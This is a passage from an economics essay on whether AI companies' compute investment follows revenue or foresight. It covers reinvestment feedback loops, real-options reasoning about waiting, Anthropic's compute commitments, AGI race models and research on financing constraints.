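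The second and third rows assume that computing and data accumulate one-for-one with output, which Cunningham and colleagues call Solow-like. If output rises 1%, the yearly additions to each stock also rise 1%. This holds at any constant reinvestment ratio, whether 60% or 150%, but not if the ratio changes. If good results excite investors and spending rises 1.5% for every 1% rise in revenue, a v × k of 0.5 has the same effect as 0.75. If companies begin to pay dividends as they mature, the loop weakens.

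Output in the model can mean either GDP or the revenue of a single AI company, and v depends heavily on which one is used. A growing company can buy more chips and data without raising their prices much, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop is already running. The economy-wide loop is much harder to detect. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

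The single-company reading can mislead because a company that improves its model may win customers from a rival, which strengthens its own loop but not the industry's. Estimating v from the fastest-growing company and applying it to the whole industry would therefore overestimate the strength of the industry's loop.

### A calibration without revenue

When Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their condition, they use only the core loop and leave out the economic loops, for simplicity and because they expect the larger loops to be slower. Including the economic loops would also require values for five more elasticities, most of which nobody has measured well.

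They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made research about 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated a fourfold speed-up from using Claude, when the index had risen about 16 points since early 2025. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but even with that figure, the core loop would have a strength of only 9/15, or about 0.6.

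The missing loops would therefore need to contribute about 0.4, which seems plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together, the growth in chips and efficiency implies that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year while revenue has tripled. If we take v × k to be log 3 / log 10, or about 0.48, the total is slightly above one, before counting data or research compute.

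This calculation is very crude. Some of the revenue growth must come from customers learning to use models that already existed, which would make the true v × k lower, and the 0.6 is probably too high as well. But the published conclusion that AI is below the threshold applies only to the core loop, and a moderate revenue loop could reverse it. A loop that runs through data centers takes years, so it does little in the short run. That delay doesn't rule out a reversal, because the condition concerns only whether growth speeds up at all and doesn't include delays.

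### Why companies might let revenue decide

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has explained why the company doesn't buy as much computing as it thinks it will need. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was on track for around $10 billion in 2026. Building and reserving a data center takes one to two years, by which time revenue could pass $1 trillion if the trend continued, and in theory the company could commit to a similar amount of computing. But Amodei said that if revenue came to only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

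In his other examples, revenue falls further short. Two more years of tenfold growth would take revenue from $10 billion to $1 trillion, but fivefold growth would take it to only $250 billion, and if the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. In the same interview, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That is a good record for a forecaster, but it isn't accurate enough for a company to risk its survival on.

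A company that buys too little computing loses some sales to its rivals, but one that buys far too much may go bankrupt before the demand arrives, even if it was right about AI and wrong only about the year. The planner in *GATE* doesn't face this risk because it can't go bankrupt. For companies, the risk is a good reason to keep investment close to revenue, even for people who are very optimistic about AI.

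Revenue is also harder to fake than most evidence about AI. Benchmark scores can rise without anyone finding the model more useful, but customers who renew a subscription have tried the product and still want to pay for it. Revenue is weaker evidence when a start-up buys AI with venture capital, because the spending then partly reflects investors' expectations about the future.

The revenue rule appeals to modelers because companies report revenue and spending every few months. A foresighted model requires an estimate of the computation needed for full automation, which is far more uncertain. With the revenue rule, modelers don't need that estimate until the final step, when they convert computing into an arrival date.

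### Forecasts that run short of money

Few timeline forecasts contain the equation I = bR, but some stop spending from growing when AI hasn't earned enough to justify more. Nesov calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems was on course to grow 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Much of that came from spending:

| Year | Cost of a leading training system |
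| --- | --- |
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

The last two rows continue the trend. Nesov considers $140 billion "borderline plausible" and thinks $770 billion probably can't happen unless AI has crossed important capability thresholds by 2030. If spending then stops growing, computing grows only as fast as chips improve, by 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years, until about 2050.

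Readers disputed the size of the slowdown. In the discussion under Nesov's post, one reader estimated growth from the supply side at about 1.56-fold a year, with chip production rising 1.3-fold and efficiency 1.2-fold. Nesov found this reasonable, since spending would probably rise slowly, and moved the estimated date of the second 2,000-fold increase to about 2045. Another reader thought Nesov was too optimistic, because research on better chips also depends on chip sales, so the 1.4-fold yearly rate might not last if sales stop growing.

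The money limit in this forecast is a judgment about what investors would tolerate, so it is less precise than a reinvestment ratio. But $770 billion for one training system would be hard to pay for out of AI companies' 2025 revenue. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* is more cautious. It reports that some companies triple the capital they receive and at least double their staff every year, but finds too little public data to tell whether revenue will catch up before the capital runs out. It tentatively suggests that leading companies could plausibly hit economic limits before July 2033, the date then forecast for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus.

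In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) base investment on a company's own budget. They forecast AI's time horizon, which the research organization METR defines as the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that AI completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

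Their model has two steps. Effective training compute determines the time horizon, and computing spent on experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. Since time horizons and computing had both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues derive that one must be proportional to the other:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Halving the growth of computing therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same and only the computing varies. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with computing, though it leveled off somewhat at the highest levels of computing.

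They then used OpenAI's projection of its own spending on computing, in which growth continues at about the historical pace until 2028 and then slows. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it must complete them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

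OpenAI's projection presumably includes money it hopes to raise, so this forecast is based on a budget and not strictly on revenue. The forecast also assumes that research depends on computing and not on the supply of researchers, human or artificial, so it cannot show an acceleration driven by software alone. That assumption looks weaker after a July 2026 statement by OpenAI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

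### When revenue disappoints

The loop can also run backward. Go back to the industry with $150 billion of computing that reinvests 60% of its revenue, and suppose a price war halves that revenue to $50 billion. Companies now buy $30 billion of chips, which is 20% of the stock, and lose 25%, so the stock shrinks by 5%. At constant chip prices, the rest depends on ε:

- At 0.5, the decline slows and the stock levels off at $96 billion.
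- At one, it goes on shrinking by 5% a year.
- At 1.5, the decline gets faster, and by the time the stock has halved it is shrinking 11% a year.

If investment responds to revenue strongly enough to make a boom self-reinforcing, a slump will be self-reinforcing too. However, falling chip prices would soften a slump considerably. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year and ε is 0.5, the stock of computing is growing again in the second year, by about 4%. Trained models also don't wear out as chips do, so a slump in revenue would be much more likely to slow AI progress than to reverse it.

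The drop can be sharper when companies have been spending more than they earn. If lenders and shareholders lose patience and spending falls from 150% of revenue to 60%, the first year's growth in the original example falls from 75% to 15%, even though revenue hasn't fallen. A reader in the same discussion guessed that if computing growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to learn to use the computing they already have.

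Nesov expects such a slowdown to bankrupt many AI companies or make them irrelevant, and compares it with the end of the dot-com boom. The largest projects around 2000 cost the equivalent of $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, only three or four times as much. By that analogy, spending in the 2030s would first fall and then recover quickly from a lower base. Nesov doesn't particularly expect this scenario, which requires AI to make no transformative advance until 2045. The chips would remain usable after a bankruptcy, and whoever buys them cheaply may find it easier to make money with them.

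In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) model booms and busts directly, with equations for supply, demand and investment. Investment rises with sales and adds to supply. Supply uses up demand, which recovers gradually. If investment is too high, companies overshoot and the market goes through repeated cycles. In the model, linking several technologies that stimulate one another can make the cycles chaotic. Roman and Bertolotti warn that AI could face another "winter", the field's name for past periods when funding and interest collapsed.

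The mechanism is believable, but there is little evidence that it applies to AI. The boom-and-bust data that the model reproduces are sales of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. The model also assumes that demand disappears once supply has met it, which describes meals or new cars better than software that people use every day.

### What investors can see coming

Suppose a hospital chain signs a five-year contract for AI services that starts next January. Under a literal reinvestment rule, the AI company would buy no chips for the contract until then, but no sensible company would wait that long. AI companies also know what their next model can do months before they sell it. More generally, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a ratio that fits past behavior can change as soon as people's expectations do.

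A forecaster who watches only revenue could also miss an acceleration in AI research, or notice it late. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might improve quickly at optimizing algorithms without improving much at the broader work that customers pay for. Research would then accelerate while sales barely changed.

They also acknowledge that investors' expectations finance AI labs' budgets more than current revenue does. They suggest treating output in their model as the company's whole budget, so that v measures how much extra money a better AI model brings in, from customers or investors. The mathematics still works, but the rule loses much of its appeal. It was attractive because it didn't depend on investors' beliefs about the future, and how much a company can raise does depend on them.

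When growth is steady, it is hard to tell whether foresight or revenue sets a company's investment. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. If its revenue tripled too, this is what a company that reinvests a fixed share of revenue would spend. A company that expected growth to continue at the same pace could spend the same amount.

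A more defensible version of the rule ties investment to the revenue a company expects when its new capacity opens:

investment today = b × revenue expected after the lead time

where the lead time is the delay between committing money and having capacity that works. This seems close to what Amodei described. He takes growth over the next year or two seriously and discounts it heavily, and he doesn't spend against the value of automating the whole economy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* similarly expects investors to scale up in stages and look at the returns before each one.

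Even this cautious rule can produce spending that looks reckless next to current revenue. If revenue triples every year and capacity takes two years to build, a company that commits 60% of the revenue it expects by then commits 5.4 times its current revenue.

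## The case for investing in steps and waiting for evidence

A company that commits 5.4 times its current revenue is betting that revenue will keep tripling. It could instead buy part of the capacity now and decide about the rest after seeing next year's sales. Economists analyze such choices using real-options reasoning. Modelers could use it as another investment rule, in which investors commit in steps and pay for the next one only if the evidence is good enough.

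### Why a positive expected return isn't enough

Business schools teach that a company should invest in a project if the discounted value of the cash it is expected to bring in exceeds its cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows that this rule is wrong when a company can't get its money back, doesn't know how the project will turn out, and could decide later. The argument, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck turned into a book, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), is now a standard part of economics.

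Pindyck compares the opportunity to invest with a call option, a contract that lets its holder buy a share later at a fixed price. The holder gains by buying if the share rises above that price, and otherwise does nothing. A company that could wait until next year to build a data center has a similar option, which it gives up by building today. The option value of waiting is the amount the company would gain by delaying until it knows more. Losing that value is a cost of building now, although it doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

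Take a data center project that costs $100 billion, this year or next. A year from now it will be worth $200 billion if demand for AI is strong and $40 billion if demand is weak, with even odds. At a discount rate of 10%, the company can

build now: (½ × $200bn + ½ × $40bn) / 1.1 − $100bn = $9 billion

wait, and build only if demand is strong: ½ × ($200bn − $100bn) / 1.1 = $45 billion

Building now passes the business-school test, but waiting is worth five times as much, because a company that waits never pays for a project that turns out to be worth only $40 billion.

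So far, delay has cost nothing. Suppose it costs the company a share x of the good outcome, perhaps because rivals sign up the customers first. If p is the chance of strong demand, building now is better when

p × x × good outcome > (1 − p) × (cost − bad outcome) + a year's interest on the cost

The left side is what the company expects to lose by being late. The right side is what it expects to save by waiting: $30 billion, which is half of a $60 billion loss, plus $10 billion of interest, for a total of $40 billion. Waiting is therefore no longer worthwhile once delay costs more than 40% of the good outcome.

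The good outcome appears only on the left. If delay is free, waiting is better by the same $36 billion in today's money whether strong demand would make the project worth $200 billion or $2 trillion. If delay has a cost, the size of the prize matters enormously:

| Project's worth if demand is strong | Share that delay can cost before waiting stops paying |
| --- | --- |
| $200 billion | 40% |
| $500 billion | 16% |
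| $2 trillion | 4% |
| $20 trillion | 0.4% |

People who expect AI to automate the whole economy are near the bottom of this table, where almost any delay is too expensive, while those who expect it to become a good software business are near the top. The two groups can agree about the theory and still disagree about whether to build this year.

In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with even odds. Building now is worth $300, while waiting is worth $386, even with the lost year of sales. The company should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642. Since the factory is worth $1,100, its value has to be about 1.7 times its cost, whereas the business-school test requires only that the value exceed the cost. Selling widgets in advance at a fixed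 price would remove the risk, but building now would still be worth $300, so the company should still wait.

AI hardware fits the theory fairly well. Pindyck's example of an irreversible investment is a steel plant, which a company can sell only to other steelmakers, who won't pay much when demand for steel is weak. AI chips could run a competitor's models, but a slump in AI would hit most of the likely buyers at the same time. Buildings and power connections would probably hold their value better.

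### Small steps as experiments

Waiting helps only if evidence arrives in the meantime. Any company can get some evidence by watching whether its rivals' customers keep paying. But nobody can find out what a much larger model will do until somebody trains one.

Suppose the company can build a tenth of the project this year for $10 billion, and the results will show whether the rest is worth building:

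| Plan | If evidence arrives anyway | If only building produces evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build everything now | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Build a tenth now, and the rest next year if demand is strong | $42 billion | $42 billion |
| Build nothing this year | $45 billion | $8 billion |

If only building produces evidence, a company that waits a year faces the same gamble, worth slightly less because any payoff comes later. Taking a small step is far better than waiting in that case, and nearly as good if evidence would arrive anyway. A company that doesn't know which case it is in should probably take the step, unless building in stages is much more expensive.

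Epoch AI's 2025 article on lead times makes this argument for AI as a whole, and calls the $25 trillion that *GATE* recommends for the first year dubious. The second phase of Colossus, a data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion. That is a lot to spend before finding out whether it was a good idea. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to expand about tenfold at a time, sell the resulting products, and then decide whether to continue.

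Each expansion also takes longer than the last, because larger projects run into slower constraints:

| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
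| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises by about one year for every tenfold increase in investment between $30 million and $300 billion. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expected it around 2035 because lead times lengthen as investment grows.

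Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases. If each adds a year to lead times, longer lead times alone would explain less than two years of the five-year delay, and a company that ordered early enough could avoid even that. The rest of the delay seems to come from taking the steps one after another. If investors won't pay for the next expansion until they have seen the returns on the last one, every lead time adds to the total. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on investors' caution as on how long construction takes.

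Epoch AI also gives reasons the argument could fail. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's economic value before customers have used it. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when projects of that size usually take one to two years. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The article mostly uses a year per tenfold increase, but its caveats give eight months as the central figure and four as plausible.

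### What has happened since

So far, spending has sped up. OpenAI's stock of computing would reach $1 trillion in 2035 if it grew about 1.5-fold a year on average, but OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026. In Patel's interview that February, Amodei estimated that the computing the whole industry builds each year was also roughly tripling. A stock worth $15 billion in mid-2025 that tripled every year would reach $1 trillion in 2029.

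Investors also seem less insistent on seeing returns first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or promised nearly $50 billion for the project, and they agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026. The work is going faster than the table of lead times suggests, partly because Anthropic's partner Fluidstack used several developers who already had sites, permits and power. Lenders expect to have paid out about $24 billion for chips by summer 2027, some 20 months after the announcement.

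The chip loan does come in about 16 stages, but they follow deliveries of equipment. They protect the lenders by matching the debt to the collateral, not by checking whether AI is paying off. Some other contracts look more like real options. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to put $5 billion into Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if it reached certain milestones. Anthropic also rents computing from Musk's SpaceX for $15 billion a year, and either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

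One year of fast investment is evidence against the assumption that investors wait for the results of one step before paying for the next. It doesn't refute a forecast for 2035, especially since the longest lead times apply to chip factories and much larger sums.

### An uncertain planner

An add-on to *GATE* replaces the planner's perfect foresight with beliefs. Users supply a list of possible automation curves, each giving the share of tasks that AI can do after a training run of a given size, and set the probability that the planner assigns to each curve. All the curves rise together at first. Then all but one flatten at a ceiling, such as 30% of tasks, while the remaining curve continues to 100%.

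The planner chooses spending to maximize

the sum over all curves of (probability of the curve) × (welfare if that curve is the true one)

Suppose one curve has a ceiling of 30%, and somebody trains a model that can do 31% of tasks. The planner discards that curve and scales up the probabilities of the others:

new probability = old probability / total old probability of the curves that remain

Potlogea and Ho tested the add-on with two equally likely curves, one in which AI stops at 30% of tasks and one in which it can eventually do them all. With *GATE*'s default settings, AI reaches 30% after the equivalent of a training run of about 10^31.9 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times what is available at the start. The odds stay at 50–50 until then. As soon as AI passes 30%, the planner becomes certain of full automation.

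They combined this with a research wedge of 10, meaning the private return to research is a tenth of its social return. First-year investment in AI fell from 24% of GWP to about 15%, which is still about $16 trillion. The wedge alone barely changes investment, so most of the fall must come from uncertainty.

The planner still spends so much partly because automating even 30% of tasks would be very valuable, so the pessimistic curve also justifies a lot of investment.

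Another reason is that this planner learns nothing by waiting. Its beliefs change only when someone trains a larger model, and in *GATE* no one else can do that. Waiting a year would leave it with the same odds and a later start, like the company that has to build something to get any evidence. The experiment that would settle the question is also very large. The add-on therefore shows how doubt affects investment, but it mostly misses the option value of waiting, which depends on information that arrives without the investor paying for it. Real companies can watch one another, so they have more reason to delay than the planner does.

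The planner's doubts are also rather limited. *GATE* always makes the curve that reaches full automation the true one, because it is mainly concerned with the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work people can. It includes only one such curve because the planner would soon rule out any alternative that departed from the true path. So the planner can doubt that full automation is possible, but it can't be wrong about how much computing full automation takes. The add-on doesn't capture Amodei's worry that demand might arrive a year late.

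This doesn't affect the fall from 24% to 15%, since first-year investment depends on the planner's beliefs, whether or not they are true. It affects every later year of the simulation, because caution always turns out to have been unnecessary. Users can't see what would happen if the world invested trillions of dollars and AI did stop at 30% of tasks.

### Fear of coming second

Pindyck recognizes that a company may have to invest quickly to keep a competitor out, and that waiting is worth less when delay is costly. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this to a race between two players to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of the prize, S the share that goes to whoever comes second, I the cost of deploying, and π the probability that the AGI is safe. If it isn't safe, both players suffer a loss of D. The payoffs are

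leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

Leading is better than following when the first payoff is higher. The catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out, and each player tries to go first whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

For the leader to expect an overall gain, however, the prize has to be larger:

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π)

Suppose deploying costs $100 billion, a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. The players will race once the prize exceeds $125 billion, but going first has a positive expected value only above $375 billion. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe worse widens this region, because the players' decision to race doesn't depend on how much a catastrophe would cost them. Sharing the prize narrows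 it, and in this example it disappears if the loser gets 40%.

The result doesn't carry over directly to data centers. The catastrophe cancels out because the follower suffers it too, but a company that builds too many data centers can go bankrupt while its cautious rival survives. If the $1 trillion loss fell only on the leader, the players wouldn't race until the prize exceeded $375 billion. Tan similarly argues that legal liability deters unsafe deployment by making the developer pay. Fear of bankruptcy should likewise restrain spending on data centers, even in a winner-take-all race.

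Tan's model also doesn't calculate the value of the option to wait, which Tan leaves to future research. It compares payoffs at the moment of deployment, so uncertainty about the prize doesn't affect the thresholds. The claim that fear of being beaten removes the reason to wait is therefore closer to an assumption than a finding, because being late is obviously very harmful if the loser gets nothing. An earlier model by Weeds (2002), which Tan cites, allows both rivals to hold back when uncertainty is high enough.

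If a competitor who builds first would take the entire market, the company considering the $100 billion project should stop waiting once it thinks the chance of a competitor building first is above roughly 40%. For a project worth $2 trillion in the good case, a chance of roughly 4% is enough.

### Buying compute before the demand is known

Some executives consider delay a greater risk than overspending. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcast *Access* in September 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. He worried that a company might plan for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in five years and then find that it was possible in three (Fortune, 2025). That November, Altman wrote in a post quoted by the technology site CIOL that OpenAI was more likely to have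 too little computing than too much, that too little would be the more serious problem, and that the company was already having to limit customers' use.

The two men's statements are good evidence that the people who sign the contracts think about the cost of being late, but weak evidence of how large that cost is, because both men were defending their companies' spending. Zuckerberg also has an advertising business that can cover the losses from a mistake.

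Amodei worried more about the opposite mistake. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported that he saw a "real dilemma" in having to build data centers before knowing how fast AI's economic value would grow. Two months later, he told Patel that buying the next year's computing was a "hellish demand prediction problem".

He illustrated it with a company that pays $100 billion for a year of computing and plans to use half for customers and half for research. The half that serves customers can support $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion if it has predicted demand correctly. In the same proportions, other levels of demand would give:

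| Demand from customers | Computing used to serve them | Computing left for research | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |

In Amodei's view, AI companies make money when they have underestimated demand and lose it when they have overestimated it. The example also shows that, unlike a steel plant, computing capacity that customers don't want can be used for research, which may produce a better model. This makes overestimating demand less harmful and weakens the case for waiting, although the research won't bring in money to pay for the capacity that year.

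Patel objected that "an actual country of human geniuses in a data center" would be worth $5 trillion of computing, and that a competitor spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion would gain a lot. Amodei agreed that the competitor would gain something but said it might go bankrupt first. He argued that returns to further spending diminish, and he expects three or four companies to survive, as in cloud computing. If he is right, a company that comes second loses far less than Tan assumes.

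The next few months showed the risk of investing too little. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but Amodei told a developer conference in May that the company was short of computing because it had seen 80-fold growth. That figure was the first quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, according to VentureBeat, so revenue and usage had roughly tripled in three months, when the plan allowed for an increase of about 80%. Fortune (2026) reports that the shortage pushed Anthropic into a partnership with Musk, an unlikely ally. Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost the market through this mistake, since its annualized revenue passed $47 billion that month.

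By the autumn, Anthropic had committed to much more spending. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. A later version of the filing put purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). About half is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, which is about one and a half times May's annualized revenue.

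This is consistent with Amodei's statement to Patel in February that a company in Anthropic's position could support hundreds of billions of dollars of computing but not trillions. These commitments are still very different from buying a little and waiting to see. According to the filing, the company must increase its revenue rapidly to meet them, but it expects revenue growth to slow.

### Customers who pilot early and commit late

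Anthropic's customers have kept much of the flexibility that the company has given up. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, the company had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum amount for several years, in effect paying them to give up the option to wait.

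*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) gives a reason why businesses might want to keep the option to wait for evidence. In the model, a business can deploy AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait. Full deployment starts earning immediately, but the business has to build its software and procedures around today's AI, so it benefits from only part of any later improvement. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the business learns how to use AI. A business that waits or runs a pilot can see next year how much AI has improved, and then deploy only if it expects to profit.

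Tewari sets the current level of AI at 1 and the cost of full deployment at 2, and calculates the value of each choice:

| Expected level of AI next year | Share of the improvement a deployed system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

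When a deployed system captures only 20% of later improvements, raising the expected level of AI from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.11 to the value of deploying now and 0.61 to the value of a pilot. So faster progress can make AI more valuable while also giving businesses more reason to postpone buying much of it. If a system is easy to upgrade, businesses should deploy it at once.

These numbers are illustrative, and Tewari chose them to show the different cases. The model also treats competition between businesses as a fixed cost of delay, without representing the race itself. (Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software.)

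A pilot brings an AI company much less revenue than a full deployment, so investors who wait for revenue before paying for the next step could misread weak sales. Sales might be weak because AI is disappointing, or because customers are delaying full deployment until next year, when they expect AI to be much better. In the second case, investors who wrongly concluded that AI was disappointing would cut spending just when prospects were improving. In the revenue model's terms, revenue would respond weakly to capability for a while, then catch up when customers committed.

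There are some signs of hesitation. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. Tewari cites a 2026 study which found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after a widely used AI assistant came out in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues, who conducted the study, attribute this to the option to wait.

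But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so customers as a whole were mostly not waiting. Much of the demand was for help with coding, where switching to a newer model is often easy, so deploying early makes sense. Waiting is likely to matter more in hospitals, banks and government offices, which may have to redesign their procedures before AI can do much of the work. Investors who rely on revenue would probably see evidence from these places last, even if the models could already do the job.

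## Can AI spending run ahead of AI revenue?

Companies that expect hospitals and banks to buy a lot of AI in 2030 have to pay for the data centers several years earlier. The foresighted and revenue-driven views differ first on whether anyone will provide that money. Unlike the planner in *GATE*, a company can spend only what it has earned and what it can raise from others.

### If investors knew what managers know

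Suppose a start-up with no revenue plans a data center that costs $10 billion and will bring in payments with a present value of $12 billion. If investors believe this, the founders can build it without any existing income by selling investors five-sixths of the project for $10 billion, and keep a share worth $2 billion.

The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that in a perfect capital market, where everyone has the same information and nobody pays taxes, fees or bankruptcy costs, a company is worth the same whether it raises money from shareholders or lenders. A project is then worth building if it earns more than investors require for its risk, whichever way the company funds it. If investors want 10% a year for the risk of owning data centers, a data center that earns 8% is a bad investment even for a company that can borrow at 4%, because the debt makes the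 company's shares riskier and they lose value.

In such a market, revenue matters only as information. Good sales might convince investors that the project is worth $12 billion rather than $9 billion, but nobody needs the sales to pay for it. Foresighted models usually assume a market like this. For example, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers AI's future productivity from capital spending and assumes that financing adjusts "frictionlessly".

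### Does investment follow cash?

Managers usually know more about a project than investors do, and they have the strongest reason to sell shares when they think the price is too high. Investors know this, so they offer less, and a company with a good project may decide not to sell shares. Lenders protect themselves by asking for collateral and steady cash flow. Money that a company has already earned avoids these problems, so it is cheaper than money raised from investors or lenders.

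Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, looked for this effect in 422 American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. They reasoned that companies which pay almost no dividends are probably the ones that find outside money expensive. If outside money were cheap, these companies would simply borrow in a bad year, and their investment would depend on cash flow no more than anyone else's. The equation they estimated was

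investment / capital = constant + a × q + c × (cash flow / capital)

where q is the company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets, a measure of how good investors think its prospects are. For the 49 companies with the lowest dividends, c was 0.46, so an extra dollar of cash flow went with 46 cents of extra investment. For mature companies with high dividends, it was 23 cents. In 1970–75, before most of the 49 had attracted much attention from investors, the figures were 67 and 25 cents.

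Critics replied that high cash flow might just be a sign of good prospects that q misses. In *Working capital and fixed investment*, Fazzari and Petersen answered by looking at working capital, such as inventories and money that customers owe. If cash flow were only a sign of good prospects, companies with a lot of it should add to both their factories and their inventories. Fazzari and Petersen found instead that spending more on one went with spending less on the other, as if both drew on a limited pool of money.

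Kaplan and Zingales gave a more damaging reply in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997). They read the annual reports of the same 49 companies and found that in 85% of company-years, the company could have invested more. Investment followed cash flow most closely at the companies with the easiest access to money. One of these was Hewlett-Packard, which had plenty of cash and a policy of financing itself.

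Kaplan and Zingales use a simple model to show why this can happen. A company has W dollars of its own and raises the rest of its investment I from outside, at an extra cost C that rises faster and faster with the amount. If F(I) is what the investment returns, the best choice satisfies

F′(I) = 1 + C′(I − W)

and an extra dollar of the company's own money raises investment by C″ / (C″ − F″). If outside money has no extra cost, this is zero, as in Modigliani and Miller's world. Otherwise it is positive, but it also depends on F″, which measures how quickly returns decline as the company invests more. They often decline more gently at higher levels of investment, so a company with plenty of cash can respond more strongly to an extra dollar than one that is short of it.

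So cash flow seems to affect investment, but how closely a company's investment follows its cash flow is a poor guide to whether it is short of money. If AI companies' investment closely follows their revenue, lenders may be limiting how much they can borrow, or their managers may be as cautious as Hewlett-Packard's. Amodei's fear of bankruptcy would keep Anthropic's investment close to its revenue even if the company could borrow far more.

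### Cash, evidence and security

Revenue can affect investment by providing cash to spend, evidence of future demand, and security for loans. Each role implies a different investment rule, and the differences are clearest in a bad year for revenue.

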